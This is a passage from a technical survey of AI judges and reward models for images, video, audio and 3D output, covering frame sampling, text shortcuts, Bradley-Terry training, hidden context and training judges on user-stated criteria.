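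Developers also discard close comparisons to get cleaner labels. The *Step-Audio-EditX Technical Report* describes keeping only pairs whose scores differ by more than 3 points on a five-point scale. If the scores are whole numbers, each pair must contain one response rated 5 and one rated 1. A judge trained on such pairs learns to tell excellent from terrible speech, but a developer improving a good speech generator needs it to rank two good recordings.

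### What specialised judges learn

PickScore, trained on Pick-a-Pic, and HPS v2, trained on Human Preference Dataset v2, both start from CLIP, a model that converts a text and an image into two lists of numbers. PickScore computes

$$s(x,y) = T \; E_{\text{text}}(x) \cdot E_{\text{image}}(y)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the picture, $E_{\text{text}}$ and $E_{\text{image}}$ the two converters and $T$ a scaling constant. Nothing in the formula represents time, so to use such a judge on video, a developer has to score individual frames and average the results.

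Automatic measures of video quality can be unreliable. *Omni-Judge* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared such measures with six PhD students' ratings of videos with sound, which Sora 2 and Veo 3 generated from 300 prompts. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. An image-based predictor of visual appeal had a tau of 0.27 for Sora 2 but 0.03 for Veo 3, and MUSIQ, a measure of image quality, had 0.13 and −0.02. With 300 clips, chance alone can produce values of about 0.08 in either direction, so neither measure distinguished the more appealing Veo 3 videos from the less appealing ones.

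VideoReward scores visual quality, motion quality and match to the prompt separately. Motion quality has no counterpart in a still image. UnifiedReward was trained on pooled image and video data, which gives it wider coverage, but its agreement with human ratings varies even between video datasets. *Plan-and-Verify Video Reward Reasoning with Spatio-Temporal Scene Graph Grounding* reports that UnifiedReward 2.0 had a correlation of 0.36 with human ratings of prompt match on one benchmark and 0.15 on another, while VideoReward had 0.45 and 0.49.

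"Quality" also has several meanings within audio. *GSRM* (2026) describes a speech judge trained on human ratings of how natural and human-like a conversation sounds. Those criteria are useful for a voice assistant but irrelevant to a recording of rain. AudioBox-Aesthetics, which covers speech, music and other sounds, gives four separate scores. Liang and colleagues compared these scores with their raters' judgments of how pleasing the sound was. Production quality, which reflects how technically clean the sound is, had a tau of only 0.06 for both Sora 2 and Veo 3, while production complexity reached 0.23 for Sora 2 and 0.25 for Veo 3. The MusicRL team similarly concluded that audio quality and match to the prompt explain only part of what people like in music.

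A judge of 3D objects has to check that all sides fit together. Text-to-3D generators sometimes produce an animal with a face on both the front and the back of its head. An image judge that scores each view separately may reward this, since every view shows a well-drawn face. Reward3D, the judge from the DreamReward project, addresses the problem by scoring several views together.

### What a judge receives

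Even a judge with ample training data can miss a fault that its input doesn't contain. Most judges receive video as still frames sampled at regular intervals. A vision encoder converts each frame into many vectors for the language model to process, so developers keep the number of frames low to limit computation. Suppose a flicker lasts two frames of a 24-frame-per-second video, about 83 milliseconds. At three samples a second, the sampled frames are 333 milliseconds apart, so they include the flicker only about a quarter of the time. Sampling also loses movement between frames and the exact timing of actions.

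An audio encoder typically cuts a recording into short windows, measures the strength of each frequency and turns the result into vectors. The recording has often lost detail before it reaches the encoder. *From Scores to Preferences*, for example, converts all its speech to 16,000 samples per second, which can represent frequencies only up to 8,000 hertz. This limit keeps speech intelligible but removes much of the shimmer of cymbals and some high-pitched hiss. *GSRM* supplements the encoder with explicit acoustic measurements, which can preserve properties that the vectors represent poorly.

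Some judges have no audio input and work from a transcript, which keeps the words but drops tone of voice, music and background noise. In Islam and Song's test of 17 judges, 13 received the speech only as text.

A judge usually receives a 3D object as a set of pictures rendered from fixed camera positions. The pictures omit the object's inside and any surface that no camera faces. They can also hide errors in shape, because a dent and a dark patch of paint may look the same under fixed lighting. Jin and colleagues' finding that strong judges did fairly well on 3D therefore applies mainly to visible appearance. It gives little reason to trust a judge with objects meant for 3D printing, where a hidden hole in the surface can ruin the print.

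### Judging generated video with sound

*Omni-Judge* tests an omni-modal model as a judge of output that combines several media. Liang and colleagues used Qwen3-Omni, which accepts text, video and audio. They wrote separate instructions for nine qualities, and the model explained its reasoning and gave a score from 1 to 5 for each. The table shows how closely its scores agreed with human ratings, measured by Kendall's tau, alongside the agreement of the best older automatic measure for each generator.

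| Quality | Qwen3-Omni, Sora 2 | Best older measure, Sora 2 | Qwen3-Omni, Veo 3 | Best older measure, Veo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound matches prompt | 0.292 | 0.124 | 0.224 | 0.229 |
| Video matches prompt | 0.142 | 0.073 | 0.074 | 0.086 |
| Sound, video and prompt agree | 0.139 | 0.070 | 0.203 | 0.216 |
| Sound and video are synchronised | 0.142 | 0.178 | 0.045 | 0.224 |
| Video quality | 0.020 | 0.064 | −0.041 | 0.070 |

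Liang and colleagues conclude that the model is strong on meaning and weak on fine timing and visual defects. Their results support the strength less well than the weakness, because on all three questions of meaning the model clearly led for Sora 2 but was slightly behind an older measure for Veo 3. All the correlations are low, partly because the human ratings vary little. For example, Sora 2 averaged 4.73 out of 5 for matching the video to the prompt, so most clips had nearly the same rating.

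The model also rated Sora 2's synchronisation higher than people did, averaging 4.37 against their 3.41. People complained of speech without lip movement. Training a generator on the model's scores would do little to correct its timing.

The team attributes the weakness to low frame rates, which seems right but incomplete. When they varied the frame rate, accuracy did not rise steadily. The version of the model that reasons before answering judged video quality best at three frames per second, with a tau of 0.126 for Sora 2 and 0.047 for Veo 3. They suggest that Qwen3-Omni can't make full use of extra frames because it was trained on videos sampled at low rates. If so, a developer would need to retrain the model at higher rates as well as give it more frames.

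*Plan-and-Verify Video Reward Reasoning with Spatio-Temporal Scene Graph Grounding* tests event order more directly. Each of its 600 test items contains two videos and two prompts that differ only in timing, such as which of two events comes first. The judge has to prefer one video under the first prompt and the other under the second. Guessing would get both right about 25% of the time.

VideoScore chose correctly 51.3% of the time under one prompt and 47.2% under the other, but got both right on only 1.3% of items. This is the pattern to expect from a judge that picks the same video under either prompt. VideoReward got both right on 0.8% of items. UnifiedReward 2.0 reached 30.8% and the paper's own judge, SG-PVR, reached 31.4%, both only a little above guessing. SG-PVR averaged 29.7% over three training runs, so its lead over UnifiedReward 2.0 is not meaningful.

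### Finding the evidence in very long video

PlaylistEval, Islam and Song's benchmark, is an extreme case of reduced input. A judge receives 128 frames from a 100-hour video collection, so evenly spaced frames are 47 minutes apart. When a search instead selected the 64 half-minute segments most similar to the question and took two frames from each, the accuracy of the best judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, rose from 71.0% to 75.4%, and that of Gemma 4 26B rose from 49.2% to 59.7%.

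Searching for better frames did not help judges fine-tuned on short video clips. IXC-2.5-Reward scored 52.7% with the search and 54.3% without it, and both versions of VideoJudge stayed below 50%.

Islam and Song examined 100 pairs that the four strongest judges got wrong. In about 61% of cases, the search had missed the decisive segment. In another 15%, it found the segment but the two sampled frames missed the decisive moment. Reasoning errors accounted for about 16%, and misreading a visible detail for 6%. Missing evidence therefore caused about three quarters of these mistakes. Sharper images changed the accuracy of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite by at most 1.3 points, which fits this explanation.

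Better search would solve only part of the problem. When the researchers limited the search to the roughly one hour of video that contained the evidence, Qwen 3.7 Flash's score rose from 67.5% to 73.6%, still far below the 93.0% agreement of human annotators. In an hour of video, 128 evenly spaced frames would be about 28 seconds apart and could miss the evidence. The judge may also have had the right frame and drawn the wrong conclusion, so the remaining gap can't be attributed to a single cause.

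### Text shortcuts

A judge may have the image it needs and still decide from the text. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, measured this in judges that score text answers about images. They trained a separate scalar judge on each of three preference datasets (VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V), starting from the 8-billion-parameter model InternVL2-8B, and tested every judge on all three. The judges averaged 91.4% on new examples from the dataset they had trained on and 68.1% on the other two.

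To see whether the judges needed the images, the team trained and tested a second set of judges with every image removed. A judge that uses the images should do much better than one that never receives them.

| Training | Testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With images | With images | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| Without images | Without images | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |
| With images | Without images | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |

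Removing the images from both training and testing lowered scores by only 1.2 points on average. The text alone was therefore enough to predict most of the labels, although the preferences were supposed to depend on the images.

In POVID, for example, the rejected answers are good answers with false details added, and these details often describe things the question did not ask about. A judge can therefore learn to penalise irrelevant description without checking whether it is true. When Li and colleagues slightly reworded the two answers in one such example, the judge scored the wrong answer higher.

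Length is a simpler clue. The preferred answer is the longer one in 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs but only 31.5% of POVID pairs, so a length rule that works on one dataset tends to fail on the other. Zang and colleagues removed pairs in which the preferred answer was much longer, to stop their judge from equating length with quality. This filtering reduces the length clue but leaves subtler ones in place. When Li and colleagues balanced the lengths in their test sets, the text-only judges lost only a little accuracy.

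They next tested what happens when the text clues stop working. For each unfamiliar dataset, they separated the examples that the text-only judge got right from those it got wrong, and compared the ordinary judge's accuracy on the two groups. The difference averaged 39.5 points and ranged from 14.2 to 57.5. Some of this gap would appear even without a shortcut, because some examples are hard for any judge. But together with the small loss from removing images, the gap is strong evidence that the ordinary judges relied on text.

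The problem can spread to later judges through shared data. VLFeedback and RLHF-V also supply part of the roughly 200,000 pairs in *BaseReward*'s default training set, and IXC-2.5-Reward used VLFeedback. *BaseReward* also reports that adding text-only preference data improved judgments about images. Text-only data can teach general skills, such as spotting a bad argument, so a higher benchmark score after adding it doesn't show that the judge relies more on the images.

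### Using a text-only judge to change the training weights

Li and colleagues' remedy turns the text-only judge into a detector of shortcuts. They train it alongside the ordinary judge, from the same starting point and on the same examples without images. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary judge's loss on an example and $\mathcal{L}_t$ the text-only judge's loss, the example's weight is

$$w = \frac{\mathcal{L}_t}{\mathcal{L} + \mathcal{L}_t}$$

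The ordinary judge then trains on $w\mathcal{L}$ instead of $\mathcal{L}$, with $w$ treated as a constant during each update.

Suppose the text-only judge gives the correct answer a 90% probability and the ordinary judge gives it 80%. The losses are 0.105 and 0.223, so the weight is 0.32. On another example, the text-only judge gives the correct answer 30% and the ordinary judge gives it 60%. The losses are 1.204 and 0.511, so the weight is 0.70. Weighting increases the second example's contribution to the loss from 2.3 times the first's to five times, so training concentrates on the example that needs the image.

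The formula also partly protects against wrong labels. A wrong label would probably produce a high loss in both judges, which would put the weight near one half. The weight approaches 1 only when the text-only judge does much worse than the ordinary one. Developers discard the text-only judge after training, so the finished judge needs no extra computation.

Average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar ones fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. Smaller versions of the model also improved on unfamiliar data, by 6.4 and 6.8 points.

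The team also had each judge pick the best of 64 answers from InternVL2-8B, with GPT-4o grading the choices. The reweighted judges picked better answers in all nine comparisons. On one benchmark, InternVL2-8B scored 73.3 without selection. Selection by the ordinary judge trained on POVID lowered the score to 69.6, while selection by the reweighted judge raised it only slightly, to 73.8.

Li and colleagues tested only text answers about images. A judge can't use the same text shortcut to choose between two generated videos, because both respond to the same prompt. But it can make the corresponding mistake of ignoring the prompt and choosing whichever video looks better in general, as VideoScore appears to do in the test of event order. One could adapt the remedy by training a second judge that doesn't see the prompt, but whether this works for generated video or sound is an open question.

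### How newer models use their inputs

Recent work suggests that omni-modal models still use their inputs unevenly. In *Omni-Modal LLMs Know More Than They Say*, An, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined how much attention a model gives to each part of its input while it writes an answer. Text received far more attention than video or audio, even when the researchers inserted text unrelated to the question.

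The models could often extract the relevant information from a recording when asked for it directly, but failed to use it when answering a harder question. As the researchers added more kinds of input, the models' accuracy on the harder questions fell sharply, while their ability to extract information stayed about the same.

In the proposed remedy, the model first describes each non-text input in words, then answers with access to both the description and the original input. This improved performance by 7.29% across seven models. The study did not test reward models, so it shows a likely cause of judges' errors but not how often it affects their verdicts. A written description can also omit details a judge needs, such as a faint click in a recording.

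Sometimes visual input dominates instead of text. An and colleagues cite work in which omni-modal models strongly favoured it when text, images and audio were equally available. A judge with this bias would reward a video for good pictures and overlook a poor soundtrack.

### Will stronger base models close the gaps?

There is good evidence that these faults come partly from weak models and may lessen as the underlying models improve. Gemini 3 Pro scored 14 points higher than GPT-4o at judging generated images on Hu and colleagues' benchmark. In PlaylistEval, Gemini 3.7 Flash, released in August 2026, beat the older Gemini 3.1 Pro by 5 points. The strongest general-purpose models also easily beat the judges fine-tuned for video, although some weaker ones scored below IXC-2.5-Reward. Larger models did better than smaller ones in most of the model families tested.

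However, a newer base model does not guarantee a better judge, because training can matter as much as the base model. The SG-PVR team retrained VideoScore2, a judge that explains its scores, on the newer base model used for SG-PVR. The retrained judge got both videos right on 11.9% of the items about event order, compared with 31.4% for SG-PVR. The original VideoScore2, which had an older base model but an extra stage of reinforcement learning, scored 16.1%. When the team kept the newer base model and changed only what the judge learned to write, accuracy rose from 20.2% when it wrote only scores to 30.5% when it wrote a list of requirements and checked them one by one.

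Audio support also lags in general-purpose models. *Modality Maturity Index* (Patel, Hupkes and Strader, 2026) gave five models 893 requests that called for particular kinds of output, such as spoken cooking instructions, and scored them out of 100 on whether they returned the right media, regardless of quality. Scores ranged from 15.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 34.9 for GPT-5.4, and audio was by far the hardest output to obtain. The result suggests developers have put less work into audio than into text, though a model that can't produce sound may still judge it well, and newer models have appeared since the test in May 2026.

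The same paper tested an AI judge on 1,499 outputs that models produced using separate media generators. The judge, which followed written criteria, agreed with human annotators 70.8% of the time overall, 66.5% for images and 74.4% for video. The annotators never saw the criteria, so some of the disagreement comes from the judge and the annotators applying different standards.

Stronger models are most likely to fix errors of reasoning and interpretation. They can't recover a flicker between sampled frames, a frequency that preprocessing removed or the back of an object that no picture shows. They may also keep learning text shortcuts as long as the training data rewards those shortcuts. A developer can check for text shortcuts in any medium by rerunning the judge with the image, sound or video removed. If its accuracy barely falls, a high benchmark score is weak evidence that it can judge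 that medium.

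## What a fixed preference does to a reward model

In the superposition example from Jin and colleagues, the researcher needs the formal explanation and the newcomer needs the coin analogy. A judge that isn't given the criterion has the same input in both cases, so a fixed choice is right for only one of them. Choosing at random doesn't help. A judge that picks the formal explanation with probability $q$ is right with probability $q$ for the researcher and $1-q$ for the newcomer. When the two criteria are equally common, any such judge therefore averages 50% accuracy on these cases, regardless of its size or how much data it was trained on.

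The ceiling is higher when one criterion is more common, because the judge can always pick the answer that criterion favors, and when many criteria agree. For example, in one pair of images of a man and a woman made of clay, one image better suggests a connection between the two people, but the images tie on whether the material is clearly clay. If a fraction $f$ of a test set is evenly reversed cases, a judge without access to the criterion can score at most $1 - f/2$. With 40% reversed cases, the limit is 80%.

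### What training does with mixed labels

Bradley-Terry training, which fits scores so that their difference predicts people's choices, does not detect that two groups of users disagree. Suppose 60% of users prefer the formal explanation and 40% prefer the coin, and let $d$ be the formal explanation's score minus the coin's. The average loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(d) = -0.6\,\log \sigma(d) - 0.4\,\log \sigma(-d)$$

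The slope of the loss is $\sigma(d) - 0.6$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(d) = 0.6$, which gives $d = \ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.405$. The judge has learned the 60/40 split correctly, but it would have learned the same gap from users who all had the same taste and found the choice close. A developer therefore can't tell from the gap whether users disagree with each other or are each unsure.

Training a policy against this judge turns a modest majority into a near-certainty. The training objective, which balances the score against drift from the starting model, has a known solution:

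$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

If the starting model was equally likely to give either explanation, the trained policy favours the formal one by a factor of $e^{0.405/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$ the ratio is about 58 to 1, so 98% of users, including newcomers, get the formal explanation.

A larger $\beta$ would not solve the problem. At $\beta = 1$ the policy gives the formal explanation 60% of the time, chosen at random regardless of who is asking, so it matches the user's wish $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 52\%$ of the time. Giving everyone the formal explanation satisfies 60% of users. A policy that knows nothing about the user does best by always giving the explanation most users prefer, so the harm to the other 40% comes from missing information, not from a fault in the optimisation.

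### Why the majority's favourite can lose

With three or more responses, the top score can go to a response that most users like less than one of the others. Suppose 60% of users rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows the share of users who prefer each row's response to each column's.

| | Over A | Over B | Over C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
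| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.4 |

If every pair appears equally often in the data, minimizing the loss makes each response's predicted total wins across its opponents equal to its observed total. The response with the most total wins therefore gets the highest score, and here that is B. B scores about 0.31 above A, and A scores about 1.24 above C. The judge then predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, although 60% prefer A to B.

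Including response C changes which response scores highest, although nobody ranks C first. Without C, A would lead B by 0.405. A would also score highest if the data compared A with B more than twice as often as they compared either with C.

B's win is a fair compromise, since nobody ranks B last, while 40% rank A last. But the loss function and the choice of pairs produce this compromise even if nobody decides whose preferences should count.

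### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this example follows a general rule. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but that the judge does not receive as input. The user's identity is one case, and the labelling instructions are another. If $p(a,b)$ is the probability that a randomly drawn person, in a randomly drawn context, prefers response $a$ to response $b$, the Borda count of $a$ is

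$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b} p(a,b)$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of responses. It is named after a voting rule in which a candidate earns points for every rival ranked below it. The theorem states that the fitted judge scores $a$ above $b$ exactly when $a$ has the higher Borda count.

The proof assumes a finite set of responses, unlimited comparisons with every pair equally likely, and a judge that can assign any score to any response. The loss also includes a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees a single solution. Real training meets these conditions only roughly. The InstructGPT labellers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which gives a comparison for every pair of those responses. But a neural network shares its parameters across prompts, so it can't set each score freely. The theorem is therefore better evidence of which way training pushes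 the ranking than of the exact scores.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot for college applicants. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of customers lose 1 unit of benefit from seeing the information, and 20% gain 20 units. On average, customers gain 3.2 units. But comparisons record only which answer people prefer, and four out of five prefer the one without the information, so the judge scores that answer higher by $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$.

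More data cannot correct this, because a comparison records which response someone prefers but not by how much. The paper proves that no deterministic method working only from such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average benefit. It also shows that, under mild conditions, the scores still rank responses by average benefit if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, as when labellers make random slips. Pooling labels is therefore a reasonable way to remove noise, but it works poorly when groups want different things.

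The Borda count also rewards dishonest labelling. In the three-response example, the 60% who favour A could falsely rank B last. The totals would then be 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B, so A would win.

The researchers tested the theory on Anthropic's preference data, in which some labellers were instructed to choose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The judge received no indication of which instruction applied. The researchers then counted how often a judge scored the harmful answer above the safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. A judge trained only on helpfulness labels did so 52.4% of the time, one trained only on harmlessness labels 3.7%, and one trained on both sets 25.1%. The judge trained only on harmlessness labels identified the more helpful answer only 49.5% of the time.

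Their proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, has the judge output a range of scores for each response. A wide range shows that people or instructions disagree about the response. When the team ranked responses by the low end of the range instead of the average, one version of the judge preferred the harmful answer 13.4% of the time, down from 32.1%. Its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. This is a sensible rule for safety, where a response that anyone finds dangerous deserves suspicion. It would not help with the superposition example, because it would give both explanations low scores, which satisfies neither reader.

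### What happens to minority groups

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, derived a lower limit on how badly a shared judge fits each group of users. If $\phi^*$ stands for the shared judge's parameters and $\phi_u^*$ for those of a judge fitted to group $u$ alone, then

$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u^*\| \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{4D}$$

Here $\eta(u)$ is the group's share of the population, $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive its preferences are, and $D$ caps the size of the numbers the judge uses to represent a response. With two groups, $\epsilon$ is the same for both, so in an 80/20 split the lower bound is four times as high for the minority. A second theorem extends the mismatch to the trained policy. The paper calls this an impossibility result, which is accurate in the sense that one score cannot fit groups with different preferences. The theorem doesn't show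 that the damage is large, since the lower bound may be close to zero.

Their experiments are more informative about size. The team used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different preferences, and trained one judge on labels from both groups in varying proportions.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
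| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the fall occurs between 1:1 and 2:1. At 2:1, the judge is already no better than guessing for the minority, who make up a third of the users, while the majority gains only 6 points.

The team then trained the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu 2 on such judges and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the untrained model, from each group's point of view. At a ratio of 10:1, across three pairs of groups, the trained model won 54–56% of comparisons for the majority but only 45–46% for the minority, so the minority would have been slightly better off without the training. Each test used only 50 prompts, so a single result is weak evidence, but all three pairs show the same pattern.

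The remedy, MaxMin-RLHF, sorts users into groups by their choices, fits a reward model to each group and then, in every round of training, updates the policy in favour of the group it currently serves worst. The resulting model won between 54.5% and 60% of comparisons for every group. In a smaller test with GPT-2, 80% of simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary training produced positive but wordy reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short, positive ones. The same review could satisfy both groups because their wishes were compatible. Users with incompatible wishes still need different answers. For example, a single explanation of superposition can't easily be both a formal derivation and free of technical language.

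### Qualities outside the judge's list

People describe at least three faults as rigidity, and each needs a different remedy. If a judge averages over users, information about the user would help. If it checks a fixed list of qualities, adding more qualities would help, and if it fails to follow explicit instructions, training it to follow them would help.

VideoScore rates clips on five qualities. A user who cares more about visual quality than motion could weight the scores accordingly, but couldn't use them to score whether a dog in the clip wags its tail.

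The list of criteria can also be too short when an AI model writes a new one for each question. *Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes "dimensional blind spots", which are qualities that a model omits when it lists criteria as one generic evaluator. In one example, the model wrote criteria for a request to analyse every company on the NASDAQ stock exchange. The criteria rewarded covering every company, but none rewarded admitting that this is impractical.

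The team then had the model write criteria in five roles: user, domain expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist. When GPT-OSS-120B wrote and applied the criteria, accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test of text judges, rose from 64.4% to 74.5%. This is good evidence that the generic lists were incomplete. But the longer lists still depend only on the question, so the researcher and the newcomer would get the same ranking.

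### When the criterion contradicts the judge's default

Jin and colleagues tested whether a judge follows an instruction that goes against its built-in preference. They first had each judge compare responses without any criterion to find its default verdict on each item. They then gave the judge the criterion and compared its accuracy on items where the default matched the correct answer under that criterion with its accuracy on items where it did not. Accuracy was lower when the criterion contradicted the default, by 26.32 points for GPT-4o-mini and 18.50 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

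A judge that ignored the criterion completely would repeat its default verdict every time and score 100% on the matching items and 0% on the others, a difference of 100 points. These two judges therefore followed the criterion much of the time.

The measured drops probably also overstate the effect of the judge's default preference. The conflicting group was built from items that the judge got wrong without the criterion. In some of them, the judge may have misread an image, and knowing the criterion would not correct that. A cleaner test would present the same pair under two criteria with opposite answers and count a success only when the judge gets both right, as the earlier test of event order in video does.

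Image judges show a similar bias toward conventional beauty. *Position* (2025), a paper on universal standards of beauty in image models, used photographs from professional platforms with labels such as motion blur and grain. The labels suggest that the photographers chose those effects deliberately. For each photograph, an image generator made a clean picture of the same subject. HPSv3, a judge trained on human choices between images, then scored both against a prompt that asked for the blur or grain. It gave the photographs significantly lower scores. The gap was much larger than in a similar test with only AI-generated images, so part of it may come from HPSv3 scoring real photographs lower in general.

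Such defaults may come from the people who supplied the labels. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026), researchers edited one facial attribute at a time in 100 portraits, making 16,000 images. They scored the images with an empty caption or with "a photo of a face", so the caption favoured no particular face. Reward models trained on human preferences, including PickScore and HPSv3, were biased toward attractive faces. The researchers also tested CLIP, the starting point for many of these models, as a control, and they conclude that the bias emerges only with preference training. A user who wants a picture of an ordinary-looking person would have to overcome this bias.

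A judge can change its scores when told about the user without serving that user better. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026), three text judges scored identical answers to 127 questions under seven conditions that differed in what they were told about the user. All three changed their scores, and the conditions explained between 7% and 30% of the variation. The paper treats any such change as an error because it assumes that an answer's quality doesn't depend on the reader. That assumption is too strict, since the coin analogy is a better answer for a newcomer. But one judge raised its scores most for a distressed and vulnerable user, while another lowered its scores most for the same user, so at least one of them must have been reacting to the label in a way unrelated to the person's needs.

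### When stated criteria conflict

A reward model's built-in preference can still affect its choice when the user has stated every criterion, because the criteria may favour different responses and the user may not have said how much each one matters. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone asking how to get to campus. One reply names two ways to travel and mentions the cost, while the other is short and recommends a single option. If naming two options and mentioning the cost together carry 70% of the weight, the first reply wins by 0.70 to 0.30, and if they carry 30%, it loses by the same margin.

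Pan and colleagues define "silent value completion" as a judge picking a winner without stating how it assumed the criteria should be weighted. They measured this with TradeoffBench, which contains 4,200 pairs of short answers to simple tasks such as comparing two numbers. Each pair has five yes-or-no criteria, and in 1,345 pairs each answer is better than the other on at least one criterion.

To rule out misreading, the team gave six open-weight judges the correct result on every criterion. The team explicitly told them to name a winner only if it was better on some criterion and worse on none, to report a conflict as undetermined, and not to take a majority vote over the criteria. All six handled every clear case correctly, yet they named a winner in 9% to 81% of the conflicts. In 577 instances, a judge chose the same answer after the team swapped the order of the answers, and all of those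 choices followed the banned majority vote.

Reasoning before the verdict nearly removed this error. Three judges with reasoning enabled broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments when they received the results for each criterion. The problem returned when judges had to read real text with no specified trade-off. In 29.8% of 400 conflicts, GPT-6.1-sol, a recent reasoning model, failed to state the weighting it relied on.

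In these results, stronger reasoning helps a judge apply a rule it has been given, but reasoning alone can't tell it whether a particular user cares more about cost or brevity. The judge can ask the user, report the conflict, or state the weighting it assumed. If it only returns a score, a policy trained on that score will learn the judge's own weighting without anyone noticing.

### The case for general preferences

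Developers still have good reasons to train judges on general preferences. General labels are cheaper, people supposedly agree on them more, and many values are shared.

The strongest argument for pooling is that the data is easier to get. Jin and colleagues could reuse 248,000 general pairs from existing collections, but had to create 69,000 pairs with written criteria, and they relied on GPT-4o to write them. Pooling also makes better use of each label. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) compares a judge that gives each of $K$ responses one score with an estimator that learns every pair separately. With the same number of labels, the upper limit on error is about $\sqrt{K}$ times as large for the estimator as for the judge, or three times as large for nine responses, because each score draws on every comparison that involves the response.

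This advantage holds only if one score per response describes people's choices correctly. If it doesn't, extra labels don't remove the error. In the example with responses A, B and C, even after a billion labels the judge would still predict that 58% prefer B to A. A separate judge for each group avoids that bias but divides the data. With five equal groups, each judge has a fifth of the labels and about 2.2 times the statistical error of a shared judge. A shared judge may therefore be better when labels are scarce and groups differ only slightly.

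The evidence for higher agreement is weak, and some of it suggests the opposite. The InstructGPT labellers, who judged overall quality, agreed 73% of the time. If the two labels were equally common, that would give a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.46, well below the 0.701 that Jin and colleagues report for judgments with written criteria. The comparison is rough, since their three annotators were authors of the paper and discarded many disputed items. Agreement on general labels may be low because annotators with the same values can read a word such as "helpful" differently, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out. That paper recommends replacing such words with specific qualities and examples.

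People who apply the same criteria to the same responses can still reach different results. Pan and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset in which several people rated the same pairs of responses both on individual criteria and overall. They predicted a person's overall choice only when one response was rated at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. On the same 2,707 comparisons, the prediction was wrong 0.6% of the time when it used the person's own ratings on the criteria and 28.8% of the time when it used the average ratings of other people. This gap weakens the claim by Jin and colleagues that an explicit criterion leaves little room for individual taste.

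*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the argument from shared values. The benchmark has 2,830 questions from different users, each with one answer written to meet that user's personal criteria and another written to avoid them. The judges did not see the user's profile, so they would score about 50% if personal wishes were unrelated to general quality.

| Judge | Arts and entertainment | Lifestyle | Society and culture |
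|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 66.6% | 67.0% | 71.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 70.9% | 66.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3% | 70.7% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |

Ma and colleagues attribute the scores above 50% to overlap between personal criteria and general ideas of quality. That is likely, but the scores overstate how much people's preferences overlap. Human annotators also rated the rejected answers lower on general helpfulness (4.30 to 4.55 out of 5, against 4.89 to 4.97 for the preferred ones), so a judge could often pick the right answer without knowing anything about the user. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both answers in every pair, which may have helped it as a judge. And since each question comes from one user, the benchmark has no reversed cases like superposition, where a judge that doesn't know the criterion can't do better than 50%.

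General preferences are a sound default for qualities that nearly everyone wants, such as correct facts and speech without hiss, and for limits that users should not be able to remove, such as refusing to help with a crime. They fail when one user wants a quality that another considers a defect. In those cases, the reward model must receive the user's criterion as input and follow it even when its training favours the other response.

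## Training a judge to follow a preference stated in words

The simplest way to give a judge the user's criterion is to add it to the input. The score $r(x,y)$ becomes $r(c,x,y)$, where $c$ is the criterion, and the rest of Bradley-Terry training stays the same. The loss that Jin and colleagues use is equivalent to

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(r(c,x,y^{+}) - r(c,x,y^{-})\right)$$

where $y^{+}$ is the chosen response and $y^{-}$ the rejected one. The two explanations of superposition can now appear in the training data twice, with the formal one as $y^{+}$ under the researcher's criterion and the coin analogy as $y^{+}$ under the newcomer's.

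A judge can be given a criterion and still not use it. Suppose the judge learned a score of the form $f(x,y) + g(c,x)$, where only $g$ depends on the criterion. Since $g$ is the same for both responses, it cancels when their scores are compared, and changing the criterion never changes the ranking. To follow a criterion, the judge has to learn how well each response fits it, and it will learn this only if the training data require it. If most criteria favour the response that people would choose anyway, a judge can reach a low loss while ignoring them.

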